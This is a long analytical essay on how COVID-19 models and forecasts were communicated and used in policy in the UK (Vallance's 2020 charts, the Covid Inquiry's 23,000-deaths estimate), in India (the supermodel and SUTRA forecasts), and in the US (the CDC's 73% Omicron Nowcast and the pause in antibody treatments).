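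In September 2020, Vallance showed a single curve of what would follow if confirmed cases doubled every week. Dent, a professor of industrial mathematics at Edinburgh, argues in *Improving Covid-19 Data and Evidence Communication* that an audience will read a lone scenario as a prediction even if it comes with caveats, and that showing an optimistic scenario beside the pessimistic one would have avoided this. By 13 October, confirmed cases had reached only about a third of the level on the curve. Vallance later told MPs that the numbers had turned out very close. Dent could reconcile this with the data only by using estimates of all infections, but the curve showed confirmed cases.

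### A plotting mistake in the second chart

Vallance's next slides showed SPI-M-O's projections of hospital admissions and deaths for the following six weeks. The government corrected the slides within days, lowering the upper limit for deaths in early December from 1,500 a day to 1,000 and the one for admissions from 9,000 a day to 6,000, according to The Independent's *Coronavirus*. Downing Street attributed the change to an error in plotting the intervals and said the central projections had not changed.

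The mistake was visible without access to the code, and the models were not at fault. Dent points out that on the original slide the range for the first day after the recorded data already spanned a factor of two, which is too wide for a forecast of the next day's deaths. He also rejects the government's note that the correction made no difference to the insights, because he thinks readers could draw none from an inconsistent chart.

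Both versions of the chart showed the interquartile range, which is a 50% interval. Even on the corrected chart, the modellers therefore gave a one-in-four chance to an outcome worse than the upper line.

### What Vallance and Whitty told MPs

The two advisers appeared before MPs on 3 November, the day before the Commons voted on the lockdown. The transcript is in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). Vallance said he had presented the curves as scenarios and added, "if it did not come across, I regret that". He said he had shown them because the public should see what advisers had seen. He directed MPs to the six-week projections, which he said had tracked events well over the previous month.

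Andrew Griffith, a Conservative MP, asked which Cambridge assumptions made the curve so different. Vallance said the groups would publish their assumptions but did not explain the difference. He called the curve an outlier but would not call it discredited. Another MP, Aaron Bell, noted that the government had published an R of 1.1 to 1.3 the day before the press conference, lower than the 1.3 to 1.5 used for the chart. Vallance replied that a worst case is supposed to use pessimistic assumptions. That is a fair reply about a planning document, but it does not explain why the government used the chart to argue publicly for a lockdown.

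Whitty said he had never used any projection beyond six weeks in advice to a minister. The former health secretary Jeremy Hunt found it odd to show the public something too unreliable for ministers. Vallance then said that the prime minister had also seen the chart. The BBC understood that both advisers had used it in the meetings where the government decided on the lockdown. So the chart was part of the evidence behind the decision, though nobody has shown that it was decisive.

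Whitty thought deaths would probably stay below the top curve's peak, but he called a return to April's level "entirely realistic" and said that even 1,000 deaths a day would put significant pressure on the health service. He accepted that the gap between 1,000 and 4,000 was "a very material question" for anyone whose support for the lockdown depended on it. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, explained that the gap mattered because hospitals had coped with the April peak, so ministers still had choices at that level, but they had almost none if the alternative was people dying in hospital car parks. A forecast matters to a decision when it moves the expected outcome across a threshold, as with the extra ward in the earlier example. The top curve was far beyond a threshold that the other curves only approached or passed.

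### The regulator's rebuke

The Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for British official statistics, intervened on 5 November. Its head, Humpherson, in *Transparency of data related to COVID-19*, wrote to Vallance that late or missing information could confuse the public and undermine confidence. He set out three rules:

- Publish the data, or their sources, alongside any briefing that uses them.
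- Publish a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions at the same time as anyone refers to it publicly.
- Publish the data behind any key decision that the government justifies with statistics.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* applied these rules to the press conference. The government had published the sources three days after the slides and had not shared the data and assumptions behind the reasonable worst case that Johnson cited.

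The regulator's rebuke was about disclosure and did not address whether the models were right or the lockdown was justified. Vallance replied the next day, in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19* (2020), that SAGE had published more than 400 items and that delays arose because his office did not own the data. He had told MPs something similar about the reasonable worst case, which belonged to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, an emergency planning unit in the Cabinet Office. The universities owned the curves and the health service owned the estimates of bed capacity, so Vallance presented material that he could not release on his own authority. Downing Street said Johnson had full confidence in him.

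Johnson conceded on 5 November that "projections vary widely" and said the decision was partly a political judgement (Osborne, 2020, *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of ‘reasonable worst-case scenario’*). This was more candid than his description the previous Saturday.

### The case without the chart, and January 2021

The government said in its defence that it had not needed the 4,000 figure. SPI-M-O had combined several models into one projection, in which hospital admissions passed the spring peak towards the end of November if nothing changed. Vallance expected deaths to match their spring peak in mid-December. Neil Ferguson of Imperial said in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown* that admissions were doubling every 17 days even with the tiered restrictions. Whitty preferred simple counts, such as the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital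 in England, which rose from 536 on 7 September to more than 2,500 at the start of October and more than 10,000 on 3 November.

This evidence was much stronger than the winter curves because it covered a short period and people had checked earlier projections of the same kind. But SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections and Scenarios* (2020) warned that the projections could not fully reflect changes in transmission during the previous two or three weeks, when most of the tiers had begun. A large survey of infections, the Department of Health and Social Care's *REACT-1 study of coronavirus transmission* (2020), estimated R at 1.56 for 16–25 October but 0.85 for 26 October to 2 November. Growth may therefore have stalled before the lockdown started on 5 November, though a single week's estimate is uncertain. Whitty also told MPs that infections were still rising among older people, who fill most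 hospital beds, so waiting two weeks for more data would have been risky.

Reported deaths in the UK peaked at an average of about 1,250 a day in January 2021, which was worse than the spring but far below 4,000. The scenarios assumed no change of policy, however, and England had by then been through one lockdown and entered another. The winter also brought Alpha, a more transmissible variant that the October curves did not include. Because the lockdowns reduced deaths and Alpha increased them, the January peak can neither vindicate nor refute the chart. The 4,000 curve can be fairly tested only against its first few weeks, and it was wrong about those.

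### The Omicron scenarios of December 2021

A year later, ministers received another set of alarming scenarios and made a different choice. Omicron was spreading quickly, and England had already adopted "Plan B", which required face coverings in many indoor places and COVID-19 passes for large venues, and advised people to work from home. In mid-December, SPI-M-O published scenarios for what might happen without further restrictions. In these scenarios, hospital admissions peaked at about 3,000 to 10,000 a day and deaths at about 600 to 6,000 a day.

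Ministers decided to wait for better evidence on how severe Omicron was, and England added no major restrictions. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland added some. Admissions in England peaked at about 2,000 a day, and deaths stayed below 300 a day. Both were below the range in the scenarios.

One reason was that Omicron caused milder illness than the earlier Delta variant. Modellers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had assumed the two were equally severe. Fraser Nelson, then editor of the *Spectator*, asked Graham Medley on Twitter why the modellers had not included a milder Omicron. Medley was a professor at the School and chaired SPI-M-O. He replied that modellers generally model what policy teams ask for, after discussing what those teams need, and that a scenario that requires no action does not help anyone decide.

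Medley was partly right, because hospital planners need to know what could fill the wards and don't need a plan for a mild wave. But ministers were deciding whether to act at all, and for that decision the most important number is the chance that no action was needed. A range built only from scenarios that require action leaves out that chance. Even if the arithmetic in every scenario had been correct, the set would have misled anyone who took its lower edge for the best possible outcome.

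Ministers did not know in mid-December that Omicron was milder than Delta. If it had been as severe, more people would have died because of the delay, so the good outcome does not prove that waiting was wise.

Medley also told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that during 2020 the government had not shared its policies with the modellers or said what outcome it would count as a success. According to openDemocracy, he said this kept them from helping as much as they could have. If modellers rely on officials to choose the scenarios, and officials do not state their aims, nobody is properly responsible for the choice.

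### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the 23,000 deaths

Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her Module 2 report on political decision-making on 20 November 2025. She judged the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late". In her view, the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), she thanked the scientific advisers, who were often unpaid, and condemned the abuse they had received.

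She was more critical of what was missing alongside the epidemic models. Decision-makers in all four nations received little substantive economic modelling, according to the Inquiry's summary, which East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces. The economic advice was also much more opaque than the scientific advice, so the slogan "following the science" gave the false impression that SAGE alone was deciding. At the November 2020 hearing, for example, Clark asked Vallance whether he could arrange for the economic analysis to be published as SAGE's papers were. Vallance said, "No, I cannot", because that was a matter for ministers and the Cabinet Office.

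Hallett recommended that in a major emergency governments routinely publish technical advice on scientific, economic and social matters "at the earliest opportunity", along with the minutes of expert groups. She also asked for a refreshed register of experts and standard terms of appointment, with pay for experts who take time away from their jobs to do the work.

The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed in its response of 25 March. It promised to refresh the register during 2026 and to review the terms by 2027. Its commitments on publication were weaker. SAGE papers will be published "as and when appropriate", and the government of the day may withhold advice if it thinks publication could do harm. The response includes no specific promise to publish economic advice. The regulator's 2020 rule, that assumptions should be published at the same time as the claim, is stricter.

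By then the Inquiry had itself been criticised over its use of a model. Its executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that England's first wave would have had 48% (about 23,000) fewer deaths if the government had imposed a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than it did. The percentage came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by his Imperial colleagues.

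Humpherson objected again in a letter of 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, writing that "established" overstated the confidence anyone could have in the figure (Humpherson, 2026). He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model simulated starting both the lockdown and the voluntary measures, which the government announced on 16 March, a week earlier than they actually began. The 23,000 figure therefore estimates the combined effect of introducing the voluntary measures around 9 March and the lockdown around 16 March, but a reader of the summary would attribute all of it to the lockdown order.

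Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Carl Heneghan, who had read values off the October 2020 chart, and Tom Jefferson went further, accusing the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. UnHerd (2025) cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns cut COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and called a reduction of almost half from one extra week "simply not credible".

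The comparison with 3% is weaker than it looks, because an average over many countries and dates is a poor guide to one week in which infections were multiplying. If infections double every four days, measures that stop the growth a week sooner stop it at about 30% of the level, so a large saving is arithmetically possible. The main dispute is whether the government's measures stopped the growth or people had already stopped it by cutting their contacts voluntarily. A model that attributes the fall to the measures cannot settle this, and shifting the dates of the voluntary measures and the lockdown together makes their effects harder to separate.

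In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the main report uses "estimated" and "could have". He held that the wider finding stood because Hallett had relied on all the evidence, not one model. He conceded less on the second objection, writing that the Imperial paper had not made its comparison clear and that Ferguson's clarification did not "change the position". The clarification does change what the number means, even if it leaves the case for earlier action intact. Connah said the Inquiry had introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries, with eight more reports to come.

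## India's national supermodel before the second wave of 2021

In October 2020, a panel of scientists appointed by India's government announced that the country's epidemic had passed its peak and could be under control by the end of February 2021. A second wave began that February. By early May, India was reporting about 410,000 new cases a day, more than four times the first peak, according to The India Forum's *Covid-19 and Indian Exceptionalism* (2021).

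### From thirty proposals to one model

The Department of Science and Technology set up the Covid-19 Supermodel Committee on 1 June 2020, and the committee reported on 18 October, according to The Wire Science's *COVID-19 Has Peaked in India, Can Be Controlled By Early 2021* (2020). M. Vidyasagar, a control engineer at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Hyderabad, chaired it. Manindra Agrawal, a computer scientist at IIT Kanpur, gave many of its interviews. Another member, Lieutenant General Madhuri Kanitkar, was a senior military doctor.

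The committee's October slides, *National Supermodel of COVID-19 with Projections*, list ten members and the committee's mandate, which was to bring together successful forecasting models, build a "supermodel" from the best of them, and measure the effects of lockdown, migration and precautions such as masks. Agrawal told Deccan Herald, in *Scientists raise questions on govt panel's claim about Covid-19 pandemic in India*, that the committee received 30 proposals, picked two models and then worked on improving them.

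Gautam Menon, a physicist and epidemic modeller at Ashoka University, told Varshney in *SUTRA modellers’ claim of India reaching herd immunity last September was wrong* that officials had originally promised a model that many groups could contribute to and that would be tested as rigorously as weather forecasts are. He said the modellers ignored this and the ministry did nothing to correct them.

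The October forecast came from a model that preceded SUTRA, although newspapers often use "supermodel" and "SUTRA" for the same thing. Vidyasagar's biography in the Institute of Actuaries of India's *SUTRA* (2022) dates his chairmanship to June–November 2020 and states that he and his colleagues developed SUTRA afterwards. Both models are mechanistic. SUTRA's creators say it learns its parameters from data, but the learning is mostly a linear regression with two unknowns.

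### Counting infections that nobody detected

The October model split infected people into those with significant symptoms and those with few or none. Both groups spread the virus and recovered at the same rates, so together they behave like the infected group in a simple SIR model. In that model, if the contact rate stays the same, cases fall only when enough people have become immune. India's new reported cases had begun to fall in mid-September, but by mid-October the country had reported only about 7.5 million cases in total, among more than 1.3 billion people. The modellers could therefore explain the fall by immunity only if a very large number of infections had gone undetected.

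The model's estimate was 60 to 65 undetected infections for every detected one, according to Scroll.in's *Ending in February 2021*. That was about double the 26 to 32 that the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the government's medical research agency, had estimated from a survey of antibodies in blood. In the committee's slides, the share of Indians with antibodies at the end of August was about 14% according to the model and about 7% according to the survey.

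In November 2020, Agrawal, Kanitkar and Vidyasagar published *Modelling the spread of SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*. They suggested that, if the model was correct, India may have reached herd immunity, with about 380 million people infected. Herd immunity is the point at which so many people are immune that each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. They added that masks and other personal precautions remained crucial.

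SUTRA allows for another explanation of a falling curve, which is that the virus has not yet reached everyone. Agrawal, Kanitkar and colleagues (2021), in *SUTRA*, divide people into susceptible, undetected, tested positive and removed. In slightly simplified notation, the central equation is

N(t+1) = b · T(t) · [1 − C(t) / (ε · ρ · P)]

Here N is the number of new reported cases, T the number of active ones, C the total so far and P the population. The contact rate is b, ε is the share of infections that tests detect, and ρ is the "reach", the share of the population among whom the virus is circulating. N and C come from reported cases, and T from the assumption that an infection lasts ten days on average. The regression then estimates b and the product ε · ρ.

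Reported cases determine only the product of the detection rate and the epidemic's reach, so very different combinations of the two can fit the same curve. For the autumn of 2020, Agrawal and colleagues estimate that India detected one infection in 32 and that the virus was circulating among 36% of the population. If India had instead detected one in 64 and the virus had been circulating among 73%, the curve of reported cases would be the same. But the 7.5 million reported cases would then represent 480 million infections instead of 240 million, and the share of Indians beyond the epidemic's reach would be 27% instead of 64%.

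The two versions give the same forecast as long as nothing changes, but they differ greatly on how bad the epidemic could get if the virus spread to everyone else. Agrawal and colleagues prove that infinitely many values of ε fit any series of reported cases, so a modeller needs outside information to choose one. They later used an antibody survey from December 2020 to get the one in 32, which is close to the ICMR's figure and far from the 60 to 65 of October. A neural network trained only on reported cases would face the same ambiguity.

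### The forecasts and the case counts

In October, the committee forecast minimal active symptomatic infections by the end of February if people kept up their precautions, and warned that active infections could otherwise reach 2.6 million within a month. Agrawal told the German broadcaster DW that active cases, then around 800,000, would drop below 40,000.

The forecast was accurate by some measures. The committee projected a total of 10.6 million symptomatic infections, and India had confirmed a little over 11 million cases by late February. At the end of December, Vidyasagar said the predictions were "holding up pretty well", according to *India may have COVID-19 under control by February, says top scientist*, which was true at the time. But India still had 152,895 active cases in late February, almost four times Agrawal's figure. The explanation behind the forecast was also doubtful.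 In October the committee had put the share of Indians with antibodies at about 30%, but the ICMR's survey found only about 20% around the turn of the year. Overestimating immunity made a second wave look less likely than it was.

In late February, Agrawal told The Hindu, in *Second national wave of infections unlikely, says expert*, that the model implied 300,000 to 500,000 more confirmed cases over about ten weeks. On 9 March he tweeted that there would be no "second wave", according to The Caravan's *Scientific uncertainties, weak institutions, and nationalism led to COVID-19 devastation*. Cases were already rising by then. Science Chronicle's *How can India contain the COVID-19 second wave?* (2021) reported nearly 200,000 cases on 14 April. By early May, India was recording the forecast's ten-week total in little more than a day, and these counts were too low because testing could not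 keep up.

On 2 April, *COVID-19 second wave in India may peak by mid-April, say scientists* (2021), a news agency report in Udayavani, described a new SUTRA forecast. The same day, a senior official called the modellers to a meeting, and they have given two accounts of what they said there. They gave one in *Scientists working on SUTRA model for charting trajectory of COVID-19*, a statement issued through the government's press office in May. Vidyasagar gave the other to the broadcaster NDTV, as Scroll.in reported. Agrawal tweeted a further forecast on 25 April.

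| Forecast of the second wave's peak | Date of peak | New cases a day at peak |
|---|---|---|
| News agency report, 2 April | mid-April | not stated |
| Meeting of 2 April, official statement | by the third week of April | about 100,000 |
| Meeting of 2 April, Vidyasagar's account | 15–22 May | 120,000 |
| Agrawal, 25 April | 4–8 May | up to 440,000 |
| Reported cases | first week of May | about 410,000 |

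The forecast of 25 April was good, and Agrawal and colleagues cite it as a success. But it came about ten days before the peak, and hospitals in many states were already overwhelmed. India had passed the first wave's peak of 98,000 cases a day in early April, so cases exceeded both versions of the 2 April forecast almost immediately.

SUTRA's method helps explain the earlier failures. Agrawal and colleagues divide an epidemic into phases. When the contact rate or the reach changes, the projected curve fluctuates until the new values settle, and they regard forecasts as reliable only after that. They later dated one period of change to the 35 days from 11 February 2021 and another to the 25 days from 30 March. The late February interview, the March tweet and the advice of 2 April all fell inside these periods. The modellers worked out the dates afterwards, but their method does check for a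 change of phase by testing whether new cases still fit the equation.

### Warnings from the genome consortium

SUTRA could reflect a new variant only after it had changed the number of reported cases. In the second half of 2020, the government had also set up INSACOG, a consortium of laboratories that looked for variants directly by sequencing virus samples from around the country. The Wire reported that four members said they had warned at least the health ministry's top civil servant about a dangerous new variant, and it dated the warning to March 2021. Rakesh Mishra, who had until recently directed one of the consortium's laboratories, said its scientists were "very, very concerned".

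Officials disputed this. Renu Swarup, who headed the government department leading the consortium, objected to the word "warning" and said she had seen no report that numbers would "go very high or rise exponentially". The two accounts are compatible, because laboratories can identify a worrying variant without forecasting how many people will catch it. Someone had to turn the laboratories' finding into a projection, for example by asking what would happen if the contact rate doubled. Agrawal and colleagues later estimated that the rate rose from 0.19 to 0.38 in February.

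A warning also came from Agrawal's own institute. On 27 March, *Second wave of COVID-19 in India* (Ranjan, Sharma and Verma, 2021) reported signs of a second wave and described the new, highly transmissible mutants as a health emergency.

### What the government did with the forecasts

Ministers' public statements matched the reassuring forecasts. Prime Minister Narendra Modi boasted in January that India had "saved humanity from a big disaster", according to The Independent. On 7 March the health minister, Harsh Vardhan, said the country had reached the "endgame" of the pandemic. The national COVID-19 task force did not meet between 11 January and 15 April, according to news reports that The India Forum cites. The government allowed election rallies and the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage, to go ahead.

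The forecasts can only partly explain the officials' optimism. Vardhan spoke two days before Agrawal's tweet, and Modi spoke before the February interview, so only the October report could have influenced Modi. Officials were optimistic even before that report, and the medical journal *The Lancet* had warned India's leaders against "false optimism" in September 2020, three weeks before the committee reported. According to The Independent, the ICMR played a major role in shaping perceptions. Many people also believed that something about South Asians or their surroundings protected them. India's low recorded death rate encouraged this belief, although a young population and uncounted deaths explain much of the low rate.

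Some officials also disliked the October announcement. Scroll.in reports that it came just before the festival season and winter, when the government wanted people to stay cautious. The committee itself had warned that festivals could spread the virus, citing a sharp rise in Kerala after Onam. A minister could not have read the October slides as support for the Kumbh Mela, because the forecast depended on precautions that such a gathering would undo. Agrawal's flat prediction of no second wave was much easier to misuse.

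The forecasts' effect on vaccination is harder to judge, because the public record does not show whether any of them affected the size or timing of the government's vaccine orders. India's roll-out was slow, and CEDA's *Will India face a third wave of Covid-19* (2021) reports that only 5.3% of people were fully vaccinated by 9 July.

An anonymous official called the model important "but not unique or determining", which seems about right. The forecasts probably gave scientific backing to a belief that ministers already held and found politically convenient. Vidyasagar tweeted that the government had sought the committee's advice only three or four times between July 2020 and the end of April 2021, which also suggests limited influence. In their May statement, however, the modellers said they had worked closely with the government and that their advice was "always" received positively.

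Some local officials prepared without a forecast of a second wave. In the district of Nandurbar, a doctor turned administrator installed three liquid oxygen plants in September 2020, and the district had its own supply when the wave came, according to the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research centre. Like the extra ward in the first section, the plants made sense even if another wave was fairly unlikely.

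### The modellers' defence and their critics

In their May statement, the modellers admitted that their 2 April forecast was wrong. They blamed the virus for changing so quickly that forecasts needed readjustment "sometimes almost daily". In a later paper, they attributed the wave to the Delta variant, which raised the contact rate and then increased the epidemic's reach from 46% to 83% of the population. Loss of immunity can also increase reach by making people susceptible again. Agrawal said that the ICMR's first antibody survey may have misled the team by overstating how many people had been infected. Vidyasagar conceded that his predicted peak was "off by quite a bit" but argued that the timing of the peak mattered more.

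Menon agrees with much of this. He thinks the sharp rise would probably not have happened without the variants and that nobody could have predicted the wave well in advance. But he argues that the modellers should have known the limits of their method and explained them. His is the stronger argument, because SUTRA can extend a curve for as long as its parameters hold but does not estimate how likely they are to change. The prediction of no second wave depended on the parameters staying the same, and the model could not support that. Variants had already changed the course of the epidemics in Britain and Brazil.

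The blame placed on the survey is less convincing. It surprised Menon because the ICMR's surveys had shown that India was far from herd immunity, and the October model's estimate was twice as high as the survey's.

The modellers also gave no useful range of uncertainty. In October, Agrawal told Deccan Herald that the model had a 10% error probability nationally, but that figure is not a range for its predictions, and it does not show how often the actual numbers would fall within one. The later paper gives intervals for its parameters, but like IHME's first intervals, these narrow intervals reflect only the fit to past data. The paper puts the reach at 46.2%, plus or minus 0.8 percentage points, for the phase that began in February 2021, and at 82.8% for the next phase, seven weeks later.

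The slides list Manoj Murhekar of the National Institute of Epidemiology and Priya Abraham of the National Institute of Virology among the committee's ten members, although critics often said it had no epidemiologists or virologists. But neither was among the seven people who signed the committee's public statement, *Progression of the COVID-19 Pandemic in India*, and none of the journal paper's three authors was an epidemiologist. The criticism is fair if it concerns who did the modelling. Menon also objected that the model treated Indians as uniform, without separating age groups, and that the government relied entirely on one model when it could have combined several.

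Another weakness was that the committee judged the policy of the government that appointed it. It concluded that without the March 2020 lockdown, India would have had more than 2.6 million deaths by the end of August, and it endorsed the lockdown's timing. Some scientists called the exercise political. Agrawal replied, "I can't help if the conclusions support the government policy", and denied any political inclination.

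No official review of the forecasts appears to have taken place. The IDS researchers and their colleagues published an analysis of the second wave that blamed the national government for failing to prepare, but they had no power to question ministers or see their documents. It is also unclear in what capacity the modellers were speaking by 2021. Vidyasagar's biography gives November 2020 as the end of his chairmanship, yet the press still called him the committee's head the following May, and the government issued the modellers' statement. According to The Week's *No case for vaccinating children* (2022), five of the scientists found the bureaucracy limiting and later set up a website at their own expense.

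When scientists from the genome consortium spoke out in May 2021, an adviser in the office of the government's principal scientific adviser tweeted that recordings of high-level meetings would "reveal a very different story". Other scientists asked her to release the minutes of every such meeting. The minutes for 2 April would show whether the government heard a forecast of a peak within three weeks or one in mid-May.

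## The CDC's Omicron estimate and the antibody pause of December 2021

India's genome laboratories could detect a worrying variant in early 2021, but nobody turned their finding into an estimate of how far it had spread. By the end of that year the CDC had a model for making such estimates, called the Nowcast. On 20 December 2021 the agency used it to estimate that Omicron accounted for 73% of new American infections in the week just ended. The real share was probably less than a quarter. Three days later the federal government announced a pause in allocating two antibody treatments that worked against the older Delta variant but not Omicron.

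### Estimating a share before the sequences arrive

An ordinary test shows that someone has COVID-19 but not which variant, so a laboratory has to sequence the virus's genome to identify it. The median time from taking a sample to reporting its sequence was about three weeks, according to the CDC's *Interpretive Summary for December 17, 2021* (2021). The Nowcast is a statistical model that fills this gap. It uses regression to fit a trend to each variant's share in earlier weeks and extends the trend to the present week.

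The regression uses odds, which here are the number of Omicron infections for each Delta infection. If Omicron spreads faster than Delta by a constant factor, the odds grow by the same percentage every day and their logarithm follows a straight line, which is easy to extend.

Suppose Omicron caused 1% of infections two weeks ago, so the odds were 1 to 99. If the odds double every three days, they grow about 25-fold in two weeks, and Omicron's share today is 20%. If they double every two days, they grow 128-fold, and the share is 56%. The two shares differ by 36 percentage points, but forecasters can't reliably distinguish a two-day doubling time from a three-day one with only a handful of early sequences.

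The slower variant also reaches 56%, exactly a week later. Two weeks from now, the slower variant's share would be 87% and the faster one's 99%, a difference that matters little for most purposes. An error in the growth rate therefore matters most in the middle of a takeover, and it is mainly an error in timing.

### The 73% figure and its interval

| Published | Week ending | Omicron's estimated share | 95% prediction interval |
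|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December | 11 December | 2.9% | none in the CDC's summary |
| 20 December | 18 December | 73.2% | 34% to 94.9% |
| 28 December | 18 December (revised) | 22.5% | 15.4% to 31.5% |
| 28 December | 25 December | 58.6% | 41.5% to 74% |
| 4 January | 1 January | 95.4% | 92.9% to 97% |

The CDC had already made a large revision in the other direction when it published the 73% estimate. It raised its estimate for the week ending 11 December from about 3% to 12.6%, New Atlas reported.

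A rise from 12.6% to 73.2% in one week would mean that the odds grew 19-fold, doubling about every 40 hours. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who described himself as an AI engineer at a drug company, made much the same calculation within a day. The blog post Outside the Beltway's *Omicron Now 73% of US COVID Cases [Or Not?]* reproduced his argument that better data from Britain and Denmark pointed to a doubling time of two to four days. He blamed a software bug without direct evidence, but his doubts about the speed were justified, because the two estimates that the CDC published on 28 December imply that the odds doubled about every three days.

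CDC spokesperson Jasmine Reed gave reporters a different explanation. She said Omicron's speed was partly responsible and pointed to the "wide predictive interval" in the previous week's chart, according to Fox News' *CDC significantly reduces estimate of omicron prevalence in US*. That interval was wide, but the revised estimate of 22.5% and the entire revised interval fell below it. A reader who relied on the earlier interval would have thought a share under a third very unlikely.

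Jerome Adams, a former surgeon general, offered Fox News a likely reason. Some PCR tests look for three of the virus's genes but fail to detect one of them, the S gene, in Omicron. Laboratories could therefore identify suspected Omicron samples and were more likely to send them for sequencing. If so, Omicron was overrepresented in the early sequences. A prediction interval that accounts for small samples but assumes they are representative will be too narrow and centered on the wrong value.

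Few people saw the interval. The Associated Press report *Omicron now accounts for 73% of US COVID cases* (Stobbe, 2021) opened with the 73% and no range. So did NPR's *Omicron is now the dominant COVID strain in the U.S* (Michigan Public, 2021), ABC's *Omicron already dominant COVID-19 variant in US* (Mitropoulos, 2021), and *CDC reports Omicron cases rise to 73% from 12% in 1 week* in the trade publication Healthcare Purchasing News (2021). The Axios and New York Times passages that Outside the Beltway quoted also gave no range. The interval got more attention on 28 December, when David Lim of Politico posted it beside the revision in a tweet that Twitchy (2021) reproduced.

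Officials also presented the estimate poorly. At the White House briefing on 22 December, the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, gave "approximately 73 percent" in her prepared remarks without a range. Anthony Fauci, the president's chief medical adviser, then described the figure as Omicron's share of sequenced samples, although it was a model's extrapolation. The CDC had also decided to skip its written weekly summary on 24 and 31 December, so readers did not have its usual explanation of the Nowcast during the argument.

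In a New York Times article carried by the Star Tribune as *CDC slashes estimate of omicron's prevalence in U.S* (2021), the virologist David O'Connor, who was tracking Omicron in Wisconsin, pointed out that the 73% drew far more notice than the range around it. The figure had seemed high to him because it came from a relatively small number of sequences. Several headlines then presented the revision as a cut from 73% to 59%, but those figures are for different weeks. For the same week, the estimate fell from 73% to 22.5%. Even the CDC's *Interpretive Summary for January 7, 2022* (2022) assigns the 95.4% estimate to the week ending 1 January in one passage and to the week ending 25 December in another.

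### The pause and its reversal

Monoclonal antibodies are laboratory-made proteins that bind to the virus. Doctors gave them, mostly by infusion, to high-risk patients in the first days of illness to keep them out of hospital. Laboratory experiments indicated that Eli Lilly's pair, bamlanivimab and etesevimab, and Regeneron's REGEN-COV would fail against Omicron. Only sotrovimab, from GlaxoSmithKline and Vir, still seemed to work as a treatment, and the government had just 55,000 doses to distribute before January.

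Some New York hospitals acted before the CDC published its 73% estimate on Monday 20 December. Mount Sinai said the day before that it was suspending both failing drugs (Brennan, 2021, *US ships out all remaining supplies of the only Covid mAb treatment*). By Tuesday, NewYork-Presbyterian and NYU Langone had also said they would stop using them (Zimmer, Jewett and Robbins, 2021). These hospitals were probably right to stop. Even after the revision, the CDC put Omicron at 88% in New York and New Jersey for the week ending 25 December (Anchorage Daily News, *CDC pares omicron estimate to a still-dominant 59% of new U.S. cases*), while Delta still led in parts of the Midwest and New England.

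A New York Times passage in HotAir's *Hospitals are scrambling as antibody treatments fail against Omicron* (2021) describes a federal plan to decide state by state whether to pause shipments, based on how dominant Omicron was in each region. On 23 December, the health department's preparedness office and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a nationwide pause instead. An FDA bulletin, *ASPR pauses allocation of bamlanivimab and etesevimab together, etesevimab alone, and REGEN-COV* (2021), states that the pause would last "pending updated data from the CDC". The bulletin does not mention the 73% estimate or any threshold. The timing and the reference to CDC data suggest that the estimate influenced the decision, but no public document shows how much.

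The updated data came on 28 December, the same day Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, wrote to the health secretary to demand the drugs for areas with little Omicron and for clinics that could screen for the variant (Florida Department of Health, 2021). On 29 December the department resumed distribution, but only to places where Omicron made up less than 80% of cases and to clinics that could tell the variants apart, according to Gigafact's *Did Biden pause distribution of some COVID-19 monoclonal antibody treatments?* (2022). Two days later it let every state order both drugs.

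Los Angeles Times' *FDA halts use of antibody drugs that don't work against Omicron* (2022) reports that officials resumed distribution after complaints from Republican governors. The administration cited new treatment guidelines and "significant variability" in Omicron's prevalence, according to CBS News' *Omicron now 95% of new COVID-19 infections in U.S., CDC estimates*. Both accounts may be true, and the dates don't help distinguish them because the CDC's revision and Florida's letter arrived on the same day.

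HHS's *Distribution and Administration of COVID-19 Therapeutics* (2022), a set of slides from 5 January, denies that there was a pause, stating that the department "never paused allocation" of either drug to any region. Florida's members of Congress, in a letter led by Rubio (2022), wrote that the pause would have begun with the allocation of 3 January, and officials reversed it before then. That may explain the denial, and perhaps no state missed a delivery. But the announcement still had effects. Texas told doctors on 23 December to consider pausing Lilly's drug unless a laboratory had evidence that the patient did not have Omicron, and a county in North Carolina cut back its antibody treatments on 28 December, citing the federal change.

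### Three thresholds for one estimate

The government set inconsistent thresholds for acting on variant shares. FDA's *Bamlanivimab and Etesevimab Authorized States, Territories, and U.S. Jurisdictions* (2021), dated 15 December, did not authorise Lilly's drug in any state where resistant variants exceeded 5%. The advice on sotrovimab was to save it for high-risk patients whose tests suggested Omicron until the variant's local share passed 20%. The rule of 29 December stopped shipments at 80%.

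The CDC's revision of its national estimate from 73.2% to 22.5% made no difference under any of these rules, because both figures are above 5% and 20% and below 80%. With either figure, distribution of Lilly's drug should have stopped in most of the country under the strictest rule and continued under the loosest. The FDA said it also considered trends and the precision of the estimates. The decision to pause everywhere on 23 December followed no published rule, so nobody outside the government could check whether a better estimate would have changed it.

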